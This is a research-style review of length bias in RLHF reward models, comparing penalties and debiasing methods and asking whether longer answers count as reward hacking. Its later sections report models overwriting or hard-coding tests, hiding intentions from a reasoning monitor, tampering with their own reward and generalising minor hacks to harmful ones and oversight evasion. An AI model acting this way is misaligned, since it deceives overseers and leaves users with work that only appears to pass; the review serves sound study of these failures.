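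How much a model's reasoning can be shortened without lowering its score also differs between hard tests. At step 50 of its reasoning training, Vollmer's model matched the released version on one recent mathematics contest with a median of about 8,000 tokens instead of 42,000. On AIME, it scored 35% with 3,500 tokens, while the released version scored 60% with 23,400. Most of that loss occurred in an earlier training stage, in which three quarters of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need only a few hundred tokens. The model learned to be brief on those tasks and became brief on science and mathematics too, while its instruction-following score rose by 13 points.

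In the experiments by Nohara and colleagues, accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length, but on AIME 2025, their hardest test, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest answers they tried. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% across that range. Runs with strong length penalties did worse even though their short answers were quicker to generate, which let them fit more training steps into the same computing time.

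A length penalty may change more than accuracy. A LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, reports that models trained with one took more shortcuts, but their written reasoning became more faithful, meaning it more often acknowledged a hint in the question that had influenced the answer. The gain remained when reasoning of the same length was compared, and the cause is not known. In chat answers, a policy may also shift toward another feature that the reward model overvalues, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

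### Choosing the coefficient

The right α depends on how much reward a policy can earn from length alone. If α is too low, answers keep growing, and if it is too high, brevity becomes the main source of reward. Even a small α can have a large effect because the ideal policy depends on α divided by β. For example, if the reference model again has a 1 in 80 chance of stopping after each token, and the reward before the penalty doesn't depend on length, an α of 0.01 and a β of 0.1 would reduce the ideal policy's average answer from 80 tokens to about 9.

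Real training doesn't reach that ideal, so developers mostly find α by trial and error. Published values vary, so they give little guidance. Park and colleagues used 0.05 for Reddit summaries in one comparison and 0.2 and 0.5 in another. A value of 0.5 subtracts a full point for every two extra tokens. Nohara and colleagues also found that the best penalty strength varied between methods and models.

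With GRPO, the coefficient can even stop mattering. *APR* (2026) considers a group in which every answer is correct and earns 1 − β × length, where β is now the penalty's coefficient. Subtracting the average reward removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes β:

A_i = −(length of answer i − average length) / (standard deviation of length)

On such a question, a coefficient of 0.0001 favours short answers as strongly as one of 0.1. This may be why a penalty of 0.01, applied only to correct answers, did so much harm on MATH-500, where most answers are correct. APR addresses this by training only on groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

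The penalty can also vary with the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that the effect of reasoning length on accuracy depends on difficulty, so a single penalty per token is unlikely to suit every question. The adaptive length penalty, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the penalty per token by the share of the group's answers that are correct. With 16 answers per question, the penalty per token is 16 times as large when all of them are correct as when only one is. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes only answers longer than the median correct one, and places most of the penalty on the reasoning steps that contribute least.

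*LEASH* (2026) adjusts the coefficient automatically during training. The developer sets a target length, and the penalty grows when answers exceed the target and shrinks when they fall below it. Murray and Chiang tuned their word reward in much the same way, raising it when translations were too short and lowering it when they were too long. LEASH shortened reasoning by 60% on average and stayed competitive on mathematics, coding and instruction following. The developer still has to choose the target, whereas Murray and Chiang took theirs from human translations.

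## Changing the preference data and the reward model

A length penalty reduces the reward as much for a useful token as for padding. A developer can instead try to correct the score by changing either the comparisons that the reward model learns from or the reward model itself.

### Balancing and adding comparisons

The simplest change to the data is to have shorter answers preferred as often as longer ones. Singhal and colleagues grouped comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length, then discarded the extra comparisons from the larger side. If the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 300 comparisons and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would keep 200 of each.

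They also tried adding data through random pairing, which takes an answer that raters had rejected and labels it as preferred over a winning answer to a different prompt. A weak answer to the right question should still beat a good answer to the wrong one, so the reward model has to check whether an answer fits its prompt. Random pairing wasn't designed to address length, but the preferred answers in the new pairs probably tend to be shorter, because the off-topic answers all won their original comparisons and winning answers tend to be longer.

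Another variant kept only the comparisons on which an earlier reward model had been unsure, about half of the data. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, with the correlation between reward and length in brackets.

| Comparisons used | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
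| Random pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |
| Unsure comparisons only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on every dataset. The balanced WebGPT model did worse than always picking the longer answer (55.7%). On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, perhaps because long answers more often have some feature that really does win comparisons.

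Balancing worked best on Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203. These answers beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and the balanced model's answers won 44% of the time. Random pairing won 58% of the time on Stack, but its answers were 256 tokens, as long as ordinary PPO's, so its gain came from something other than brevity.

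### Counterfactual pairs

Balancing leaves pairs in which the answers differ in both length and content, so training on them still doesn't separate the effects of the two. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built pairs that vary one and hold the other fixed. They started with 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites add or remove filler and repetition but keep the meaning, while others keep the length but make the content worse, for example by replacing information or removing details. A classifier then filtered out rewrites that had changed the wrong property.

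Kim and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preferences depended on length. When the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite A at B's length (A′). If the model preferred B to A′, its original preference depended on A's length. They made several such rewrites per comparison and counted the comparison as biased if more than half of them reversed the preference. By this test, 47% of the comparisons were biased. They then trained the reward model to score B above A′, and A above a degraded version of A of the same length.

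The label for B and A′ comes from a reward model's reversed ranking, not from a human comparison. If A was better because of a detail that A′ had to drop, the new pair trains the reward model to ignore that detail. The classifier is the only safeguard against this.

The direct tests of the reward model are hard to interpret. On Chatbot Arena votes where people preferred a much shorter answer, the original model matched their choice 25% of the time and the retrained one 49%. Guessing would match half the time, so the preference for length has gone, but the test doesn't show that the model can recognise a good short answer. Its score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, rose from 49% to 51%, which is also close to guessing.

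PPO with the retrained reward model produced answers 45% shorter than PPO with the original, and the win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. Brevity alone doesn't explain the higher win rate, because a policy trained with a rival method wrote even shorter answers and won only 11.3% of the time.

### Concise examples before preference training

A developer can also start from a model that already writes briefly. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI trained vision-language models on a public dataset of images and text, and on its own curated version of that dataset, with everything else the same. At each of three sizes, the models trained on curated data were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate. They also used 1.6 to 2.3 times less computing per correct answer, which the company estimates as:

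cost per correct answer = 2 × parameters × average tokens / accuracy

These figures imply that the 4-billion-parameter model trained on uncurated data wrote almost twice as many tokens as the one trained on curated data. When DatologyAI compared answers of equal length, the curated models were still right 17.6 points more often, so most of their gain in accuracy didn't come from brevity.

The curated 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per response and got 69.1% right, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens and got 70.4%. Many questions about images have short answers, so this reduction in length may not carry over to open-ended chat. Later preference training could also undo it if the reward model scores longer answers higher.

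### A separate expert for length

The remaining methods change the reward model. Shen and colleagues trained a second model alongside it to absorb the effect of length, in four steps:

1. Start with a main expert of 7 billion parameters and a length expert of 560 million. The length expert gets a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns.
2. Add random noise to the length expert's input. The noise blurs the meaning of the tokens but leaves their number intact.
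3. Multiply the two experts' predictions together and train both so that the product fits the raters' choices.
4. Discard the length expert and use only the main one as the reward in PPO.

The third step should keep length out of the main expert. If the length expert already gives the preferred answer a high probability, the combined prediction is nearly right, and training changes the main expert very little. The main expert learns most from the choices that length can't explain.

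In one test by Shen and colleagues, ordinary PPO made answers 34% longer, while PPO with the main expert made them 14% longer. Human evaluators gave the second policy a 57% win rate against the first. But the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.39 to 0.24 for one model and from 0.18 to 0.14 for another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove the bias completely.

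Nothing forces the small model, the length expert, to learn only length. In tests with BLOOMZ models, it predicted raters' choices almost as well as the main expert (just under 67% against just over 67%), which suggests that it had also learned a good deal about content. Discarding it may lose some useful information.

### ODIN's two scores

*ODIN* (2024) describes a cheaper version that needs no second model. The reward model produces two scores from the same internal representation, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L), and training fits their sum to the raters' choices. An added loss pushes the two scores apart:

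length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

The loss is lowest when the score Q is uncorrelated with length and the score L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term penalises overlap between the weights that produce the two scores. Reinforcement learning then uses only Q.

On a set of human comparisons in which the longer answer won 66% of the time, Q's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, only slightly below the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model. The new reward model still did far better when the longer answer had won. It got 82% of those comparisons right and 45% of the others, while the ordinary model got 87% and 39%.

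The way the loss measures correlation may explain this. It calculates the correlation between Q and length across the preferred answers to many different prompts, and separately across the rejected ones, so it never compares the lengths of the two answers in a pair. Q can be uncorrelated with length in each group and still score the longer answer to a given prompt higher.

The ODIN paper reports many runs of PPO and a simpler algorithm with different settings, and compares the best results at each answer length. At 210 tokens and above, ODIN beat an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight college students also compared length-matched models on their answers to 60 prompts. They preferred the answers from training with ODIN to those from training with a length-penalized reward model, by a wider margin for longer answers. Because the lengths were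 matched, this is stronger evidence than most win rates in this field.

### Correcting scores after training

Both of these methods require training a new reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing one. They collect a set of answers with their scores and estimate f, the average score at each length. To compare two answers, they subtract the difference that length alone would predict:

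corrected gap = [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)] − [f(|y₁|) − f(|y₂|)]

Suppose an answer of 1,000 characters scores 2.0 and one of 400 characters scores 1.6. Answers of about 1,000 characters score 1.9 on average, and those of about 400 score 1.2. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.1 for the longer answer and 0.4 for the shorter one. The shorter answer therefore ranks higher by 0.3 after the correction, although its raw score was 0.4 lower.

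Huang and colleagues estimate f with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives the most weight to answers of similar length. Unlike a fixed penalty, it can fit a reward that rises steeply at first and then levels off. A few hundred scored answers are enough for the estimate, and correcting the scores of 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on a single processor.

The method assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones, so it treats any average difference in their scores as bias. If longer answers are in fact slightly better, the correction also removes the part of the difference that reflects quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents another way to remove length bias, also questions whether human preferences are independent of length.

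Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because the penalty made some models prefer short answers. Combining the two raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, and the few models that got worse lost about a point at most. When Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores to label pairs for DPO, the length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than with uncorrected labels.

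### Editing the reward model's neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) changes the reward model while it is scoring, without retraining it. The researchers ran 500 examples through a reward model and found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with length or with one of four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. When the model scores a new answer, the method holds those neurons at their median values, so their activity no longer varies with length. The edit affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1% in another, FsfairX. Most of these neurons were in the early layers, which fits the idea that length is a shallow cue.

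The table shows results from Shinoda and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs that FsfairX had labelled. Win rates are on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

| Scores used for labelling | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 26.1 | 32.1 | 1,968 |
| Original | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 |
| Fixed length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 |
| Calibration | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 |
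| Neuron editing | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 |

Neuron editing improved both win rates but left answers almost as long as before. The edited FsfairX still chose the longer answer about 63% of the time, the same as without editing. With the other reward model, that share fell from 55% to 52%, but answers still didn't get shorter. The length signal may be spread over more neurons than the edit changed.

Calibration shortened answers, but a separate test suggests that it can overcorrect. In RM-Bench, the better answer is the more elaborately styled one in easy comparisons and the plainer one in hard comparisons. Calibration reversed the bias of the reward model FsfairX, from favoring elaborate answers to favoring plain ones. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on hard comparisons and fell from 88% to 60% on easy ones, so overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

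Fein and colleagues developed an internal edit called probe nulling, with a narrower goal. Wordiness shouldn't make the reward model prefer an incorrect answer, though the model needn't be neutral about length in general. For each of a set of mathematics questions, they wrote a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. They report that the edit met this goal without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy.

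### Letting the prompt set the length

A single correction for every prompt ignores the fact that some questions need longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where people tend to want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy. They add a third output to ODIN's design. It reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

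R(x, y) = Q(x, y) + w(x) × L(x, y)

They tested it on WebGPT against ODIN and length balancing. The error columns group comparisons by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral | Average length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
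| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN mostly moved the errors from one group to the other, while the adaptive model reduced errors in one group and raised them in the other by less than those two methods did. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%, and the rest were ties. Bu and colleagues also checked four kinds of Reddit question and found that the adaptive model relied more on length for the kinds where human ratings also depended more on it.

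But the labels "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" depend on which answer raters preferred, not on an independent judgement of what the question needed. The weight w(x) comes from the same raters' choices. If raters reward length on some kinds of question because long answers look thorough, the adaptive model will learn to reward it there too.

Another approach makes length matter only when the prompt mentions it. The Bradley–Terry model normally compares two answers to one prompt. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, add comparisons of two prompts for one answer:

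P(x₁ fits y better than x₂) = exp(R(x₁, y)) / [exp(R(x₁, y)) + exp(R(x₂, y))]

A 150-word answer to "Explain photosynthesis" should score lower if the prompt adds "in at most 50 words", and higher if it adds "in at least 100 words", than it does with the original prompt. Each comparison uses the same answer with two different prompts, so neither the answer's quality nor its length can explain the difference in score. The reward model has to learn whether the length suits the request. Software can count the words, so creating these comparisons doesn't require another language model.

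Cai and colleagues found that reward models trained the ordinary way on length instructions quickly learned to check length and neglected quality. They report that their reward model judged quality better than ODIN and random pairing did, and that the corresponding version of DPO produced the best answers, which were also shorter than those from the other methods.

### Length instructions, effort settings and stop tokens

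A limit in the prompt also specifies how long the answer may be, which no reward model can work out from the question alone. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that a capable model should treat a limit such as "300 words or less" like any other instruction. It adds maximum lengths to the prompts of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so a model has to give a good answer within the limit and can no longer win by writing more.

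*LIFEBench* (2025) finds that many models could keep to medium length limits but that most struggled with very short or very long ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently managed 8,192 words. Models tuned for long documents often wrote too much when prompted for a short answer.

Some commercial models also have a setting for how much they write. OpenAI's reasoning effort setting mainly controls the reasoning, not the wordiness of the final answer. Raising it from medium, the default, to high multiplies output tokens by 1.6, according to DatologyAI.

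Software can also shorten answers while the model writes them, by making the end symbol more likely. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) raises the symbol's score once an answer passes a length typical for the model. On its own, this cut off 59% of answers partway through a sentence or a block of code, so the method allows the boost only at the end of a sentence or a completed block, and adds an instruction to answer in about 200 words.

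Together these measures cut output by 48% across three open models, and no answers ended partway. The instruction alone cut output by 45%. An AI judge gave the answers 8.0 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for the full-length ones and 6.5 for full-length answers cut off at the same length. The judge also found requested information missing from 23% of the answers, up from 13%, though a manual check showed that it reported too many such gaps. With one of the models, the 200-word target lengthened answers to mathematics questions from 183 tokens to 260, because they had been shorter than the target.

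### What each method needs and assumes

| Method | Needs | Assumes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Enough comparisons to discard some | Without an imbalance in length, a reward model will learn from content | Reward accuracy; PPO with simulated raters |
| Random pairing | Existing comparisons | Checking relevance reduces reliance on length | Reward accuracy; PPO with simulated raters |
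| Counterfactual pairs | A model to rewrite answers | Length can change while content stays fixed | Reward accuracy; PPO on AlpacaEval |
| Length expert | A second model during training | A small model with a noisy input learns mainly length | PPO with human and AI judges |
| ODIN | One extra output | Quality is uncorrelated with length | PPO with human and AI judges at matched length |
| Calibration | A few hundred scored answers | Long answers are no better on average | 33 reward models; DPO on AlpacaEval |
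| Neuron editing | Access to the reward model's internals | A few neurons carry the length signal | Two reward models; DPO on AlpacaEval |
| Adaptive weighting | Two extra outputs | The prompt shows how much length should count | Reward accuracy; PPO with GPT-4o as judge |
| Response-conditioned training | Prompts with added length limits | Length matters when the prompt mentions it | Reward models; DPO |
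| Stop-token control | Access to token scores during generation | An answer can end early without losing what matters | Completeness and quality with an AI judge |

The studies disagree about which methods work. ODIN beat a length penalty in its developers' tests, but Bu and colleagues found that it roughly tied with an ordinary reward model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it won only 11.3% of its comparisons. The two less favourable results come from developers of competing methods, who rebuilt ODIN on other models and data.

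Length balancing also had mixed results. It beat ordinary PPO on Stack, but on WebGPT, Bu and colleagues found that it lost 45% of comparisons and won 25%. After balancing, Singhal and colleagues' reward model was still right 62% of the time on Stack but only 53% on WebGPT. Balancing seems to help when the reward model can learn something other than length from the comparisons, and the WebGPT comparisons apparently contained little else for it to learn.

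## Whether length exploitation is reward hacking

Researchers often cite overlong answers as an example of reward hacking. In a 2025 post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic defines the term as "taking actions which achieve high reward despite violating the intent of a request". Padding seems to fit this definition, since it raises the reward and gives readers text they didn't want. But formal definitions also depend on how answer quality changes, and in many experiments on length, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

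### Three definitions applied to length

Length exploitation counts as reward hacking under the informal definition if part of the gain in reward came without a matching gain in what the developer wanted. Growth in length doesn't show this by itself. Singhal and colleagues found stronger evidence in their WebGPT runs, where rewarding length alone worked almost as well as using the reward model.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

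J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. In one example, a robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two cleaned. If it earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen.

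In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people make small edits to improve summaries of Reddit posts. When an edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 62.6% of the time. So for some posts, the reward model favoured a longer summary that people liked less. One such reversal is enough to satisfy the definition, because two policies can differ only on that post.

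This definition is both too narrow and too broad to settle the question. It requires the true reward to fall, so it excludes padding that does the reader no harm. But it covers almost every reward model, with or without a length bias. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. The definition also describes a pair of reward functions, not a training run, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular model has hacked its reward.

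Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a test for whether a particular training run is reward hacking. The proxy, meaning the reward used in training, must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, such as the SFT model, and the policy trained on the proxy must end up with a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. Training on it produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them on the ramps were stuck.

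Laidlaw and colleagues say that merely mediocre output needn't count as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls their definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the same reward model can pass or fail depending on how it is used. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and the base policy scored 16.4 on it. Policies trained on a smaller reward model scored 9.2 without any penalty and 16.8 with a well-chosen KL penalty.

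A researcher who calls a length-biased run reward hacking in this sense has to show that the longer answers are worse than the SFT model's, and they usually aren't. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO in three settings where the reward was exploitable.

| What the policy could exploit | Exploitation, before and after PPO | Usefulness, before and after PPO |
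|---|---|---|
| Approval of agreement with the user | 34.1% → 67.6% of cases | Helpfulness 44.8 → 79.2 |
| Preference for length | 142 → 341 tokens | Overlap with reference summaries 22.8 → 24.1 |
| Visible code tests | 3.8% → 56.9% of cases | Held-out tests passed 31.6% → 37.1% |

Answers more than doubled in length but matched the reference summaries slightly better than before. By the last column alone, none of the three cases is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, not even the coding case, where the model gamed its tests more than half the time. (The paper's text describes coding performance as collapsing below the starting model's, which doesn't match these pass rates.) The coding model did get worse if the developer's goal includes not cheating on tests. The length case may also count as reward hacking if the goal includes not wasting the reader's time, but overlap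 with a reference summary is a poor measure of that.

### Pushing a reward model past its range

The best argument for calling length exploitation reward hacking is that quality can rise at first and then fall as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human judgements at every step, they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

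They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The starting policy has a gold score of zero, and both gold-score curves rise, peak and fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. Past the peak, more training raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score, which is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues' definition describes. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold is the point where the gold score returns to zero. If the formulas hold that far, the score reaches zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about seven times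 for reinforcement learning. A policy can therefore get worse for a long stretch of training and still be better than the model it started from.

Gao and colleagues didn't measure length in these curves, but they use it to explain two ways a reward model can fail. In the first, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers too long for that to hold. In the second, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and the policy adds length without information. They expect the first to cause most of the eventual fall in quality. The second would make quality rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't necessarily make it fall, so it would fit the informal definition but not the formal ones.

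They also report that optimised policies in related experiments wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Beigi and colleagues found the full pattern in their length setting, where performance peaked early and then declined as the reward kept rising. At the end of training, the policy still won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call exploiting writing style, particularly length, the most common form of reward hacking. They argue that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, which preserves easily measured features such as length better than subtler ones such as concision. They apply the same argument to reward models that grade individual steps of reasoning, some of which score longer steps higher even when the logic is the same.

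The survey defines reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that score well while the true objective gets worse. It relies heavily on Singhal and colleagues for its claims about length, but their PPO policies beat their starting models on all three datasets. Their study is good evidence that much of the reward came from length, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse.

### Three sources of longer answers

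Some of the growth in length comes from errors in the reward model, some from the raters' preferences and some from the training loss. The term "reward hacking" fits some of these sources better than others.

The term "reward hacking" best fits cases where a policy exploits errors in the reward model. The summarisation reward model undervalued edits that people liked because they shortened a summary, so a policy could gain reward by writing text that the raters would have marked down.

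Raters also prefer many longer answers. People in Stiennon and colleagues' study preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones, and correcting for length lowered that preference by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the model's advantage over one trained only on example summaries. But the preference-trained model's summaries also improved most on coverage of the important points in a post, and covering more points takes more words. A policy that learned to write these summaries learned to produce what raters preferred, as its training intended.

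If raters choose a long answer only because it looks thorough, the policy has accurately learned their mistake. Gao and colleagues treat this mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimisation that their experiments don't capture. Whether it is reward hacking depends on whether we take the true reward to be what the raters chose or what they wanted. In one standard example of reward hacking, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, which fooled the people watching into rewarding it. A padded answer that impresses a hurried rater is a milder version of the same problem.

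Length growth caused by how the loss is calculated isn't reward hacking under any of these definitions. GRPO, for example, divides each answer's loss by its length, which tends to make wrong answers longer. The policy gains no reward from the extra length, because wrong answers earn zero at any length, and a perfect reward function wouldn't stop the growth.

A developer could separate the three sources by experiment. Showing the trained policy's answers to new raters would reveal whether the reward model had misjudged their preferences. Giving those raters time to check each claim would reveal how much of the preference came from appearances. Training again with the same loss, but with a reward that doesn't rise with length, would isolate the effect of the loss's arithmetic. Singhal and colleagues ran a similar experiment to the third, using their harmlessness reward, and PPO no longer lengthened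 the answers. The boundaries between the sources would still be unclear, because features such as length are partly informative about quality, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

### Whether length came first

Other cases of reward hacking came before length exploitation. Skalse and colleagues mention several, which the table lists alongside cases from language technology.

| Year reported | System | What it exploited |
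|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Circuit designed by artificial evolution | Radio signals from nearby computers, used instead of building its own oscillator |
| 2012 | Translation systems tuned on BLEU+1 | A formula that was too generous to short outputs |
| 2016 | Boat-racing game agent | Power-ups it could collect by circling instead of racing |
| 2017 | Robot hand | A camera angle that hid its failure to grasp |
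| 2018 | Atari game agents | Errors in learned reward models |
| 2020 | Reddit summarisers | Errors in a reward model |
| 2022 | InstructGPT-style models and ChatGPT | A preference for long answers |
| 2025 | Coding models | Tests they could modify |

Length exploitation arguably appeared early in language technology, but the first failures were outputs that were too short. BLEU needed a brevity penalty from its introduction in 2002, and Nakov and colleagues reported in 2012, four years before the boat race example, that tuned systems wrote too little. These systems exploited length in much the same sense as chatbots do, except that they raised their scores by writing less.

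In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported an early case of overoptimisation against a model of human preferences. They trained summarisation policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries, became unreliable sooner. It agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. The reward model favoured longer summaries, but the task called for summaries under 48 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show that length caused the decline.

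Long answers were, however, among the first faults of this kind that ordinary users of chat assistants met, since OpenAI listed verbosity as a limitation on the day it launched ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues sort these faults into four levels, from lowest to highest: exploiting surface features such as length, taking shortcuts in reasoning, manipulating the judge, and interfering with the tools and tests that produce the score. They expect models to move up the levels as they become more capable. The levels don't match the order in which the behaviors appeared, though. They place tricks with camera angles on the highest level, and the robot hand used one in 2017, before ChatGPT launched.

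### Longer answers and altered tests

Coding models can gain reward by interfering with the tests that grade them. *SimHack* (2026) describes GRPO training runs on 992 LeetCode problems in which a flaw in the testing software lets the model overwrite the checks. In another set of 950 problems, the prompt includes example tests, so the model can hard-code the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. As with a length-biased reward model, the score is easier to raise than the quality it stands for, and training reinforces whatever raises the score.

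A policy can learn to exploit length gradually, because its ordinary answers already vary in length and training can reward the slightly longer ones. Overwriting a test is closer to all-or-nothing, since the policy either finds the exploit or doesn't. In Beigi and colleagues' coding runs, reward and performance diverged earliest and most abruptly, as soon as the model discovered how to exploit the tests.

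Exploiting the tests also takes some knowledge of how the grading works. A model can drift toward longer answers without representing the reward model, but to overwrite a check it has to write code that affects the test. Gao and colleagues left deliberate manipulation of the reward out of their analysis because they thought their 2022 models weren't capable of it.

Reward models also seem to represent length exploitation more like sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) than like cheating on coding tests. Beigi and colleagues trained detectors to recognise exploitative answers from a reward model's internal activity, then tried each detector on the other exploits. Detectors transferred between length and sycophancy with scores of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but transfer to or from the coding exploits scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

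Length exploitation is also harder to hide than test exploitation, because anyone can see that an answer is long, though not always that it is padded. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and others in which a monitor read coding models' reasoning and detected when they exploited their tests. When training also rewarded the models for satisfying the monitor, they learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning but continued to exploit the tests. The harm differs too, because padding wastes time and money and can hide an error, while a program that passed only because its tests were altered may fail when someone relies on it.

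### Whether harmless hacks lead to worse ones

The difference between a mild exploit like padding and a serious one like sabotage would matter less if learning the first made a model more likely to use the second. The Alignment Forum post *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* lists three ways a model might come to exploit a reward: by imitating examples, by finding the exploit by chance during reinforcement learning, or by generalizing from exploits it learned on other tasks. Length exploitation in PPO is an example of the second way.

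Another Alignment Forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, tests whether reward hacking learned on some tasks carries over to others. Its dataset contains 8,993 invented tasks in which a model can gain reward by doing something forbidden. In one, a drone earns points for each hot spot it photographs after a fire, and carries a welding torch that could make new ones. After fine-tuning on exploits that did only minor harm, GPT-4.1 successfully exploited tasks where the exploit required serious harm 78% of the time, up from 28%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate at which it evaded oversight from 23% to 50%.

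The tasks all have a similar structure, and the prompts explain how the reward works, so a habit can carry over more easily than it would in ordinary use. The tasks also don't test length exploitation directly, because the model responds with a list of commands and the exploits are forbidden actions rather than padded prose. Wang and colleagues describe two more studies with worrying results, neither of which starts from length. In one, Denison and colleagues led models through a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and some went on to tamper with their own reward. In the other, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to exploit coding tasks later showed behaviour resembling sabotage.

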